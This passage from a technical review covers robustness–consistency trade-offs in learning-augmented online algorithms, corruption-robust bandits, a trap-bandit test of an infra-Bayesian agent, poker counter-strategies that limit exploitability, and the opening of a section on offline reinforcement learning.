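With λ = 0.5, a skier who correctly expects a long season rents for four days and then buys, paying 14 instead of 10. The worst case comes after a wrong forecast of a short season, when the skier rents for 19 days and then buys, paying 29 instead of 10. For any buying price, the consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast is wrong by η days, the ratio is also at most

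(1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT),

where OPT is the lowest possible cost for that season. Suppose the forecast is 12 days but the season lasts 8. With λ = 0.5, the skier pays 14 instead of 8, a ratio of 1.75, which is within the bound of 2.5.

The performance of the skier who trusts the forecast fully also degrades gracefully. Kumar and colleagues prove that this skier never overpays by more than the error in days. In the 100-day season, the forecast is wrong by 91 days and the skier overpays by 90. The ratio is unbounded only because the error can be arbitrarily large. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against confusing smoothness with robustness, since a loss that grows slowly with the error can still become large when the error is large.

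### Why no rule does better on both measures

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that the compromise is essentially the best possible for a skier who does not randomise. Suppose the forecast is a long season and the skier plans to buy on day t. If the forecast is right, the skier pays t + 9 instead of 10, so a consistency of 1.4 requires buying by day 5. If the season instead ends on the day of purchase, the skier pays (t + 9)/t times the minimum, which is at least 2.8 times when t is 5 or less. By the same argument, as the buying price rises, a consistency of 1 + λ forces a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ.

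According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), if skis cost b, a skier who wants a robustness of r must buy them between day b/(r − 1) and day b(r − 1). The best possible consistency is then r/(r − 1), so a skier who wants a robustness of 3 can have a consistency of 1.5 at best.

Choosing the buying day at random helps, as long as the season's length does not depend on the choice. Wei and Zhang prove that a robustness of γ then allows a consistency no lower than

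γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)),

and a randomised rule by Kumar and colleagues essentially achieves this when the buying price is high. For γ = 3, the limit is 1.22 instead of 1.5.

A forecast can also give a probability for every possible season length, as a Bayesian's beliefs would. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) compares the skier's average cost with that of the best policy for the true probabilities. If the skier overpays by at most about √b when the forecast is right, where b is the price of buying skis, then some wrong forecast makes them overpay by at least about b · log b. For a price of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, these amounts are 100 and 92,000. A Bayesian can therefore add a worst-case guarantee and overpay only a little when its beliefs are right, but the guarantee is weak.

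### Small errors near a threshold

After a short forecast, the compromise with λ = 0.5 waits until day 20 to buy. Buying on day 10 instead would cost no more when the forecast is right, because the season would be over by then. It would also lower the worst ratio after a short forecast from 2.9 to 1.9.

Waiting makes sense because the forecast may be slightly wrong. If the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 10, a skier who buys on day 10 pays 19, while one who waits pays 10. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) studied rules that buy at various times between these two. The rules all have the same consistency and robustness, but those that wait longer are smoother. In simulations with λ = 0.5, even the smallest random errors raised the worst average ratio of the rule that buys on day 10 from 1.5 to about 1.7.

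Waiting makes the average ratio worse. Suppose the forecast has an 80% chance of being on the right side of 10 days. In a continuous-time version of the problem, Benomar and Perchet's upper bound on the average ratio is 1.6 for the rule that buys on day 10 and 1.8 for the rule that waits until day 20. A designer should wait if they expect many small errors and buy earlier if they expect large ones.

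In other problems, a tiny error does far more damage. In *one-max search*, a trader sees a series of prices between 1 and 100 and must accept or reject each one immediately. A trader who rejects them all has to take the last price, which may be 1. Consistency and robustness now measure the trader's worst-case share of the highest price, so higher is better. Without a forecast, the best rule is to accept the first price of at least 10, which guarantees at least 10% of the highest price.

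Now suppose the trader has a forecast of the highest price. Bo Sun and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best combinations of consistency c and robustness r satisfy

c · r · 100 = 1.

A trader who wants at least 50% of the highest price when the forecast is right can therefore be sure of only 2% when it is wrong. Algorithms on this curve are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other algorithm improves one measure without worsening the other. Poker players face a similar trade-off between exploiting an opponent's weaknesses and being hard to exploit.

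Under Sun and colleagues' rule, this trader waits for a price of 50 whenever the forecast is 50 or more. If the forecast is 50 and the highest price is also 50, the trader gets 50. But if the highest price is 49.99, the trader rejects it and may end up with 1. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm *brittle* if an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can reduce its performance to its robustness level.

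They found the same flaw in a search problem. Someone looks for an object on a straight road without knowing which direction it is in, and walks back and forth in ever longer trips. One Pareto-optimal rule sets the trip lengths so that the searcher turns back exactly at the forecast position on one of the trips. If the forecast is right, the searcher walks at most 3 times the distance to the object. If the object is just beyond the forecast position, the searcher turns back just short of it, walks twice as far in the other direction, and then returns. The total is about 9 times the distance, no better than the best rule without a forecast.

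### Repairing brittleness

In the search problem, the searcher can walk a random distance past the forecast position before turning back. If this extra distance averages half the forecast distance, the guarantee for a correct forecast worsens from 3 to 4, but the expected ratio rises to at most 4.24 if the object is 1% further away than forecast. The robustness stays at 9.

Benomar and Perchet repaired a rule for one-max search in a similar way, by randomly lowering the price the trader waits for. A moderate amount of randomness reduces both consistency and robustness by about 21%, so the repaired rule is no longer Pareto-optimal.

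Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, found that the trader does not need to randomise. With a forecast of 50, any threshold between 25 and 50 preserves the guarantees of 50% and 2%. The trader has to wait for a price of 50 only if the forecast is 100. The brittle rule's threshold jumps from 25.5 to 50 when the forecast reaches 50. Their rule instead raises the threshold gradually, from 25.5 at a forecast of 50 to 50 at a forecast of 100.

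With a forecast of 50 and a highest price of 49.99, the trader now gets at least 25.5. But the trader may also accept 25.5 when the forecast is exactly right, where the brittle rule would have secured 50. Consistency does not reflect this loss because it measures only the worst result over all correct forecasts. The payoff can also still collapse, but only at a point further from the forecast. With a forecast of 100, for example, the trader waits for 50 and can end up with 1 if prices peak at 49.

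Let E be the forecast divided by the highest price, or the reverse, whichever is smaller. The share of the highest price that the trader gets is then at least

c · Eˢ, with s = ln 100 / ln(100r) − 2,

if c is at least about 22%, and it never falls below r. For traders in this range, no Pareto-optimal algorithm can have a guarantee of this form with a smaller s. A trader who wants 50% when the forecast is right has an s of 4.6, and is still sure of 31% when E is 0.9. A trader who wants 80% has an s of 18.6 and is sure of only 11%. Asking for more when the forecast is perfect therefore weakens the guarantee when it is nearly perfect.

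### When brittleness is unavoidable

In *one-way trading*, the trader can exchange money a little at a time as the exchange rate changes. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle, so trading gradually does not protect these algorithms from sudden losses.

Suppose rates lie between 1 and 100, and the trader wants to guarantee at least a quarter of what exchanging everything at the highest rate would bring. While the rate rises towards the forecast peak, the trader should exchange only enough to keep this guarantee, because any money held back will earn more at the peak. Exchanging more than that just before the peak would not be Pareto-optimal, so at that point the trader has secured only the guaranteed quarter.

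With a forecast peak of 60, the trader ends with about 30 per unit of money if the rate rises to exactly 60. If the rate stops just short of 60 and then falls to 1, the forecast was nearly perfect, but the trader ends with about 15, less than the roughly 16.5 that the best rule that ignores the forecast would have guaranteed.

To avoid this, Elenter and colleagues let the trader specify a *profile*, which sets the lowest acceptable share of the best result for each range of forecast errors. Their algorithm determines whether any trading rule can satisfy the profile and, if so, provides one. Suppose the trader with a forecast of 60 wants the highest possible guarantee when the forecast is within 10% of the true peak, and at least a quarter of the best result otherwise. The algorithm then secures 44% of the best result whenever the forecast is within that 10%. The trader gets about 26 instead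 of 30 if the rate peaks at exactly 60, but about 26 instead of 15 if it peaks just below 60.

The new rule was tested against the Pareto-optimal rule on 100 artificial worst-case series of rates, each rising steadily to a peak within 10% of the forecast and then falling to 1. It did 20% to 50% better when the peak was lower than forecast, 10% to 20% worse when the peak was higher, and 22% better on average. On 20 series of real Bitcoin rates, it did better in 12, by roughly 15% to 30%, and worse in 8, by at most about 10%. The new rule therefore seems worthwhile when forecasts are usually close but rarely exact, though the trader has to know roughly how close.

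### Exponential trade-offs

In ski rental, the worst ratio rises only moderately as the skier comes closer to trusting the forecast fully. The trade-off can be far steeper when each choice affects the cost of later ones. In a *metrical task system*, an agent is in one of several states and incurs a cost each round that depends on its state. Moving between states adds a cost that depends on the distance between them. For example, a company may have to decide each hour how many servers to run, when switching them on and off is expensive.

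Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, designed an algorithm that receives suggestions from an adviser. Its total loss is at most 1 + ε times the adviser's and at most 2^(O(1/ε)) times that of a cautious algorithm that ignores the adviser, where O(1/ε) means at most a constant times 1/ε. They proved that this exponential growth in 1/ε is unavoidable in general, but if the distances between states have an upper limit, the factor grows only as a power of 1/ε.

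*The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (Ali, 2026) gives more exact results for a related problem, which can be pictured as matching passengers to taxis along a road. Each passenger needs a taxi immediately, each taxi can take only one passenger, and the goal is to minimize the distance taxis drive to reach passengers. A forecast suggests a taxi for each passenger.

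Suppose there are two taxis, at kilometres 0 and 1, and each can take one passenger. The first passenger is at 0.05. The next is forecast to be at 0, so the advice is to send the distant taxi. If the forecast is right, following the advice takes 0.95 km of driving in total, while sending the near taxi takes 1.05 km. An agent that must stay within 10% of the optimum when the forecast is right therefore has to follow the advice. But if the next passenger is at kilometre 1, the taxis drive 1.95 km when 0.05 km would have been enough, which is 39 times as far.

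Ali shows that the lowest worst-case ratio a deterministic agent can guarantee with two taxis is exactly 1 + 4/ε, which is 41 for ε = 0.1. For the same ε, the ratio is 841 with three taxis on a straight road and at least 16,841 with four. A randomised algorithm can guarantee a bound of roughly e^(2/ε) that grows only slowly with the number of taxis, but for ε = 0.1 this is almost 500 million, before smaller factors. With enough taxis, no randomised algorithm can have a substantially smaller exponent.

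An algorithm can have these worst-case ratios and still degrade gracefully. If the forecast never suggests the same taxi twice, Ali's deterministic algorithm has a cost of at most 1 + ε times that of following the forecast, so its cost grows only in proportion to how much worse the forecast's plan is than the best one. The ratio becomes huge when the best plan has a cost near zero, as in the example with two taxis, where the actual loss is less than 2 km. An older algorithm for metrical task systems avoids the exponential factor by adding a fixed loss proportional to the largest distance between states, which is better when that distance is small compared with the agent's total costs.

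### When mistakes are small and reversible

The trade-off almost disappears for an agent that plays the same slot machines many times, so a designer may not have to decide in advance whether to prepare for fixed average payoffs or for payoffs chosen by an adversary. If each machine has a fixed average payoff, the regret of a good algorithm grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Exp3 also handles adversarial payoffs, but its guarantee is much weaker, with a bound on regret that grows roughly as √T.

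*Tsallis-INF* (2018) presents an algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate both against an adversary and in a random world. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) defines a *best-of-both-worlds* guarantee as regret of order √T against an adversary and ln T in a random world, without the agent having to know which it faces.

The algorithm estimates each machine's total loss in the same way that Exp3 estimates payoffs. In the version described in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), with losses between 0 and 1 in each round, it plays machine i in round t with probability

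4t / (Sᵢ + ν)²,

where Sᵢ is the machine's estimated total loss and ν is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If a machine loses Δ more per round than the best one, its total falls behind by about Δt, so the chance of playing it shrinks to about 4/(Δ²t). For a difference of 0.2, that is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. The expected loss from trying the worse machine in round t is about 4/(Δt), and adding this up over all rounds gives a total proportional to ln T. If an adversary keeps the totals close together, the algorithm continues to play both machines often.

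For two machines, the textbook's bounds on regret are

32 · √T against an adversary, and 256 · (1 + ln T)/Δ in a random world.

Over a billion rounds with Δ = 0.2, these are about a million points and 28,000 points, or about 0.001 and 0.00003 points per round.

Real environments may be mostly random but contain some fake data, such as fraudulent clicks or reviews. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) measures the total corruption, C, by adding up the largest change the adversary makes to any machine's payoff in each round. The paper presents an algorithm that degrades gracefully. It does almost as well as possible without corruption, and its additional regret grows in proportion to C, even though the agent does not know C. The paper also proves that any algorithm with optimal regret in an uncorrupted world must have regret at least proportional to C under corruption.

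Not every good algorithm for random worlds has this property. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), which improves the regret bound to nearly the best possible, explains why some standard algorithms fail. Suppose one machine gives a point 80% of the time and another 60%, and the agent permanently drops any machine that seems clearly worse. An adversary can get the better machine dropped by making it give nothing for its first 50 pulls. Because the agent never tries that machine again, it then loses an average of 0.2 points a round, or about 200,000 points over a million rounds, from at most 50 points of corruption.

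An agent that never drops a machine can keep checking its beliefs, because each trial loses at most one point and the machine is still available in the next round. But a skier who has bought skis cannot return them, and a trader cannot go back to a price after rejecting it, so one wrong decision can determine the whole result.

The bound against an adversary also grows with the size of the possible losses. It would be 1,000 times higher if a single pull could lose 1,000 points instead of 1. Like the theorem about Exp3, these theorems would not apply if a pull could end all future payoffs.

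## Experiments in simulated bandits and poker

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a *trap bandit*, a choice between slot machines in which a single pull can lose 1,000 points. The agent was either fully cautious about the trap or not cautious at all. Poker researchers have tested many degrees of caution between these extremes and found that a small amount reduces profit surprisingly little.

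### The trap bandit

The trap bandit has two machines. One pays a point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the machines differ only in these odds. In a risky world, each pull of the 70% machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported results imply that this chance is 1% and that each run lasts 100 pulls. A pull of the trapped machine is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other machine. In a safe world, a pull of the wrong machine earns only 0.4 points less on average than a pull of the right one.

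All the agents begin with even odds on which machine pays more. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability of either 1% or 99% to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to this, and judges each machine by its expected payoff in whichever kind of world is worse. Some of the Bayesian agents use *Thompson sampling*, meaning they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

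| Agent | Median regret, 99% of worlds risky | Runs with a loss of 1,000, same worlds | Median regret, 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, right prior | 9.6 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, wrong prior | 609.6 | 65% | not tested |
| Thompson sampling, right prior | 28.8 | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| Thompson sampling, wrong prior | 595.2 | 64.5% | not tested |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior put the risk at 1%. The misinformed Bayesian kept pulling the trapped machine until it lost 1,000 points, which proved that the world was risky. The chance of such a loss within 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the 65% in the experiment. Regret rises by 9.6 points with every pull of the trapped machine, whether or not the loss occurs. It is therefore highest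 in the runs where the agent never lost 1,000 points and so never stopped pulling.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, which means it chose the worse machine in 99 of its 100 pulls. It learned from the payouts which machine paid more and then avoided that machine, as a pure pessimist about the trap would. The machine it kept playing pays the same in safe and risky worlds, so its payouts gave the agent no evidence about which kind of world it was in. Even 100 pulls of the better machine without a loss would be only weak evidence of safety, since this happens 37% of the time in a risky world.

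Whether the infra-Bayesian agent is preferable to the Bayesian with the 1% prior depends on the share f of worlds that are risky. If the medians are treated as averages, the two agents have the same regret when

9.6f + 39.6(1 − f) = 609.6f + 0.4(1 − f),

which gives an f of about 6%. The medians are good enough for this purpose. The misinformed Bayesian should make 63.4 trapped pulls on average in a risky world, for a mean regret of 609. The infra-Bayesian agent's mean is higher than its median, because a 4% chance of disaster implies about four trapped pulls per run instead of one, but this moves the break-even point only to 6.4%.

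The experiment leaves out Bayesians with less extreme priors. A Bayesian that always picks the machine with the higher expected payoff will avoid the better-paying one if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, since 0.7 − 10 · 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian that started at 10% would have acted almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent, with the same large regret in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in the table therefore comes from guarding against the trap, which a Bayesian can also do. The infra-Bayesian agent does so without anyone having to choose a probability for the risky world, but it cannot use good evidence that traps are rare.

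### Two smaller tests

The choice of Bayesian agent for the comparison matters even more in the earlier example of two machines, where the first machine's chance of paying out is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, and its regret is highest, at 0.3 points per pull, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with a Bayesian agent that is certain of specific values for which the first machine is better. That agent plays the first machine, and its regret is 0.5 points per pull if the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8.

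Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two intervals would also choose the second machine, since it would expect 0.6 points from it and 0.5 from the first. The test therefore shows a disadvantage of one dogmatic prior. The infra-Bayesian agent also does not minimize worst-case regret. An agent that played the first machine at random 37.5% of the time would never have an expected regret above 0.19 per pull, although its guaranteed payoff would be 0.36 instead of 0.4.

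Their other test is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on a predictor's forecast of the agent's choice. An open box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box pays 10a dollars on average and taking both pays 1 + 10(1 − a), so taking only the closed box is better when a is above 55%. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown danger to guard against.

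Aryal and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems in which actions do not affect later rounds. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Safe play and profitable play in poker

Most of the poker experiments use two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Researchers measure winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand. Luck affects results so much that it takes over a million hands to be 95% sure that a player with an advantage of 10 millibets a hand is the better one.

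In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by switching to another strategy. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is also a *maximin* strategy, meaning that it has the best worst case over all possible opponents. In poker, it will at least break even on average against anyone, if the players take turns in each seat. A player who is purely pessimistic about the opponent would therefore choose it. This guarantee is worth more than the one a pessimist gets with unknown slot machines, because the rules of poker limit what an opponent can do. But an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit a weak opponent.

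A *best response* is the most profitable strategy against a particular model of the opponent. A Bayesian agent would play it if that model summed up the agent's beliefs. The strategy's *exploitability* is how far its average result can fall below the equilibrium guarantee against the worst-case opponent.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured how brittle best responses are. They watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for millions of hands, and modeled it by counting how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. They then computed a best response to each model, using a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands as identical.

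Each best response beat the program it was designed for, often by a lot. The best response to one very weak program, A60, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it, while an approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93. But the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. The best response to A60 lost to every other opponent, by 305 to 701 millibets a hand.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

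Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*. Imagine that before each hand, a hidden coin flip decides how the opponent will play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise it can play however it likes, knowing the agent's strategy. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the strategy σ with the highest value of

p · (profit of σ against the model) + (1 − p) · (profit of σ against its worst opponent).

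This is the robust agent from the first section that gives the worst case a fixed weight, here 1 − p. It plays the ordinary equilibrium when p = 0 and a best response when p = 1.

For any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. Such a strategy would do better on the first part of the sum and at least as well on the second, so its total would be higher, but the restricted Nash response already has the highest total. A designer can therefore choose how much exploitability to accept and adjust p to get the most profitable strategy within that limit.

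Johanson and colleagues chose p for each of the seven programs so that the exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand in the simplified game. They then played the resulting strategies against all seven programs and the approximate equilibrium strategy. Averaging their results over the seven models gives the following winnings in millibets a hand.

| Strategy | Against the program it was designed for | Against the other opponents |
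|---|---|---|
| Best response | 563 | −152 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 35 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 64 | 55 |

The restricted Nash response does better than the equilibrium strategy if the model is right, and only 20 millibets a hand worse if the model is wrong. If the opponent is the expected one with probability w and could otherwise be any of the others, the restricted Nash response is better than the equilibrium strategy when w is above about 12%. A best response is better still when w is above about 34%.

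The second threshold is low mainly because A60 and another failed program, A80, were so easy to beat. With models of the other five programs, the best responses won 145 millibets a hand against their intended opponents, while the restricted responses won 115. Against other opponents, the best responses lost 54 and the restricted responses won 46. An agent with one of these five models should therefore be about 77% sure that the model fits its opponent before choosing the best response.

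The robust strategies also performed better when the opponent changed slightly. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were produced by running the same method for different lengths of time. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted Nash response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, compared with 111 for the one designed for S1239.

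### Teams and tournaments

A player who doesn't know which opponent to expect can prepare several counter-strategies and learn which one works. Johanson and colleagues built teams of four counter-strategies and used a bandit algorithm to choose which strategy in a team to play, treating each one as a slot machine. The teams played matches of 1,000 hands against the four programs the strategies were designed for, and against two programs that other researchers had developed.

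The team of best responses had the highest average winnings against the four familiar programs, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against the other three because it did badly each time it tried an unsuitable strategy. The team of restricted Nash responses lost to none of the programs, and it won more against the two unfamiliar ones than either the equilibrium strategy or the team of best responses. This is encouraging, since a model of the exact opponent is rarely available, but two programs are a small sample.

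Tournament rules affect how much caution is worthwhile. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes a computer poker event that ranked programs by total winnings. The winner lost to each of the next three programs but won enough from the weaker ones to come first. An approximate equilibrium strategy that lost to nobody finished second, by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Neither program was a restricted Nash response, but the result shows why a player may give up some safety for profit.

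*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) later tested an agent that chooses among a team of prepared robust strategies under tournament conditions. The agent estimates how well each strategy is doing and adapts its choice, because estimating everything the opponent might do would take too many hands. Bard and colleagues found that this agent would have won the event for exploiting opponents in the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

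A match against two professional players in 2007 was less informative. In one session, a team that included two restricted Nash responses lost 145.5 small bets to the professional Phil Laak over 500 hands. Johanson reports that luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 6 small bets, which amounts to about 134 over 500 hands. A bug also stopped the team from learning after any hand in which a player folded.

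### Trusting the model only where there are data

A restricted Nash response applies the same p to the whole model, including situations in which the opponent has never been observed. Johanson and Bowling (2009) show in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this can defeat the purpose of the method. They built models of an overly aggressive program, assuming that it always called in situations they had not observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the resulting strategy easier to exploit. It also made the strategy less profitable against the real program, because the strategy relied on mistakes that existed only in the model.

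Even a million hands of the program playing itself were useless for the older method, because the program never entered many parts of the game. Johanson and Bowling got much better results by watching the program play against a simple opponent that never folded.

Their solution, the *data biased response*, sets the trust separately for each situation. If the agent has seen the opponent act n times in a situation, one version assumes that the opponent follows the model there with probability

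Pmax · n / (n + s),

where Pmax is the highest trust allowed and s is a constant. With Pmax = 1 and s = 1, the trust is zero with no observations, one half after one and 90% after nine. Where it has no data, the agent plays as if it faced the worst possible opponent.

Johanson and Bowling tested several such formulas. An agent that switched to full trust after one observation still relied on errors in the model, but one that required ten observations or raised its trust gradually did not. With a gradual rule, the strategies performed well with anything from 100 to a million observed hands, although 100 hands added very little profit. They also remained useful when the data came from the program playing itself.

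The formula is closely connected to credal sets. Johanson and Bowling prove that with Pmax = 1, the data biased response does best in the worst case over a set of priors, each worth at most s imaginary observations in every situation. These are the priors of Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. The same worst-case criterion gives a best response when the set contains only one prior and an equilibrium strategy when it contains all priors.

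### Larger games

Computing a restricted Nash response normally means solving the whole game, which is impossible for the biggest ones. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, adapted the method to look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of what follows. They also bound its exploitability. Leaving out errors in these estimates,

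exploitability ≤ gain · p / (1 − p),

where the gain is the profit against the model above the equilibrium value. An equilibrium strategy never falls below that value, so the restricted Nash response would not be worth playing if its weighted gain were smaller than its weighted worst-case loss.

At p = 0.5, the bound allows an exploitability as large as the gain. In experiments with Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, the exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. Against opponents close to equilibrium, however, errors in the estimated values could make the exploitability larger than the gain. In full no-limit hold'em, Milec and colleagues reported results only for the version that plays a best response. It beat SlumBot, a well-known program, by a wide margin, but they consider such a strategy too brittle for real matches.

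Their method assumes that both players are rational beyond the moves it examines, so it can miss later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) demonstrates this with a game of Battleships on a board of four squares, in which each player hides one ship. The opponent always leaves the top-left square until last, so a player who hides their ship there always wins. The older method did not find this strategy until it looked three of the opponent's moves ahead.

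The new method also applies the opponent model to the rest of the game, and it found the winning square immediately. In Leduc hold'em, it more than doubled the winnings against two opponents that made their mistakes late in a hand, but the advantage over 1,000 randomly generated opponents was only about 2%. The method saves computation by considering only a few ways to continue the game. When these were poorly chosen, it could not find an unexploitable strategy even when set to produce one.

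### Checking the strategy instead of the model

For a given p, exploitability varies with the opponent model, so a designer does not set it directly by choosing p. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) have the agent calculate a strategy's exploitability before playing it. The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action. It responds only to habits that clearly differ from equilibrium play, and assumes the smallest difference consistent with the data. It then tries several values of p, calculates how much the best possible opponent could win against each resulting strategy, and rejects any strategy that could lose more than a fixed limit.

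This limits the expected loss against every opponent, including one who knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. Unlike the guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's agent, this limit doesn't require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent's model is false, its profit may fall, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents for 800 hands each, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. The gains below are relative to an equilibrium strategy and averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

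| Method | Average gain, chips a hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Equilibrium until sure of a profit, then a best response | 0.034 | no limit |
| Coin flip between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Robust response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Robust response with the limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

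The coin flip earned slightly more than the robust methods but was over 13 times as exploitable. The method that switched from full caution to full trust earned the least, and lost money overall against three opponents, because it kept spending money on tests that were never conclusive. A fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as the method with the limit, but its exploitability only happened to stay low. In another test, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

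The limit made a much bigger difference against opponents designed to trick the agent. One of them played badly at first, then switched to the best response to the agent's play. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

This safety limits the agent's winnings while evidence is scarce. The agent earned only 18% of what perfect knowledge of the opponents would have allowed. Among the 12 opponents that made small errors everywhere instead of a few large ones, it found a profitable deviation against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a somewhat larger game, it gained nothing from three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, because the situations where they made those mistakes came up too rarely.

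The exact check of exploitability takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, which has 288 situations that a player can tell apart. Full Texas hold'em is far too large for this check. The restricted Nash responses from 2007 were exploitable for about 100 millibets in the simplified game, but they could have been more exploitable in the full game.

### Why a little caution is cheap in poker

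Full caution greatly reduces an agent's reward in both settings. In the trap bandit, the cautious machine yields 0.3 points a pull in a safe world instead of 0.7. In the 2007 poker experiments, the equilibrium strategy won 64 millibets a hand from the seven programs instead of 563. The two settings differ mainly in what an agent can get by being partly cautious.

An agent in the trap bandit can pull the better machine on a random tenth of its pulls. It then gets a tenth of the extra reward in a safe world and about a tenth of the expected loss in a risky one, so the trade-off is nearly linear. Poker players can do the same by choosing at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response, but a restricted Nash response offers a much better trade-off. Against one of Li and Huang's opponents, which called too often, a restricted Nash response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's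 gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

The likely reason is that a poker strategy combines many separate decisions, some of which offer much more profit than others for the same risk. When an opponent plays close to equilibrium, several actions are often almost equally good. A best response always picks the one that is slightly better, which makes it predictable and easy to punish. Li and Huang call this extreme tie-breaking. Giving some weight to the worst case makes the agent abandon these choices first and keep the ones that exploit the opponent's large mistakes. In the trap bandit, the extra reward and the danger come from the same pull, so the agent cannot get one without the other.

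The benefit of exploiting an opponent within a safety limit depends on the opponent. In Li and Huang's tests, the best response to the opponent with the smallest errors had an exploitability of 3.01 chips a hand, and an agent limited to 0.15 could get almost none of its gain. Some games also offer no compromise between playing safe and exploiting the opponent. Milec and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe position where one move leads to a draw, while another wins against the expected opponent but loses to a perfect one. If a win and a loss count equally, the agent should take the risk when p, the probability that the opponent plays as expected, is above one half, and choose the draw otherwise.

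The size of the possible loss matters too. In the trap bandit, a trapped pull loses 24 times as much on average as a good pull gains over the safe machine, so a Bayesian with a 1% prior on the risky world avoids the better machine altogether if about 3% is added to that prior. In Leduc hold'em, the highest exploitability of any best response was only about five times the average gain, so an agent can put half its weight on the worst case and still profit from the opponent's mistakes.

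A poker player can also learn about its opponent without the risk of being exploited, by playing an equilibrium strategy until it has enough evidence to exploit a mistake. Li and Huang's agent may wait a long time for that evidence, but it loses nothing on average while it waits. In the trap bandit, by contrast, the safe machine provides no information about the trap, and each test of the other machine might lose 1,000 points.

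## Experiments on learning from fixed data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent has to choose its policy from a fixed set of records of somebody else's decisions. Unlike an agent in bandits or poker, it cannot try an action and learn from the result. A hospital, for example, may want to derive a treatment policy from the records of past patients without experimenting on new ones. Most methods are pessimistic and rate actions lower when the records contain little information about them. Researchers have also tested Bayesian agents on the same datasets, and which approach performs better depends largely on how good and how varied the recorded behaviour was.

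### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions. Each action's reward varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent sees only the records.

| Action | Number of records | True average | Average in the records | Margin | Average minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| B | 100 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
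| C | 1 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.00 | −0.70 |

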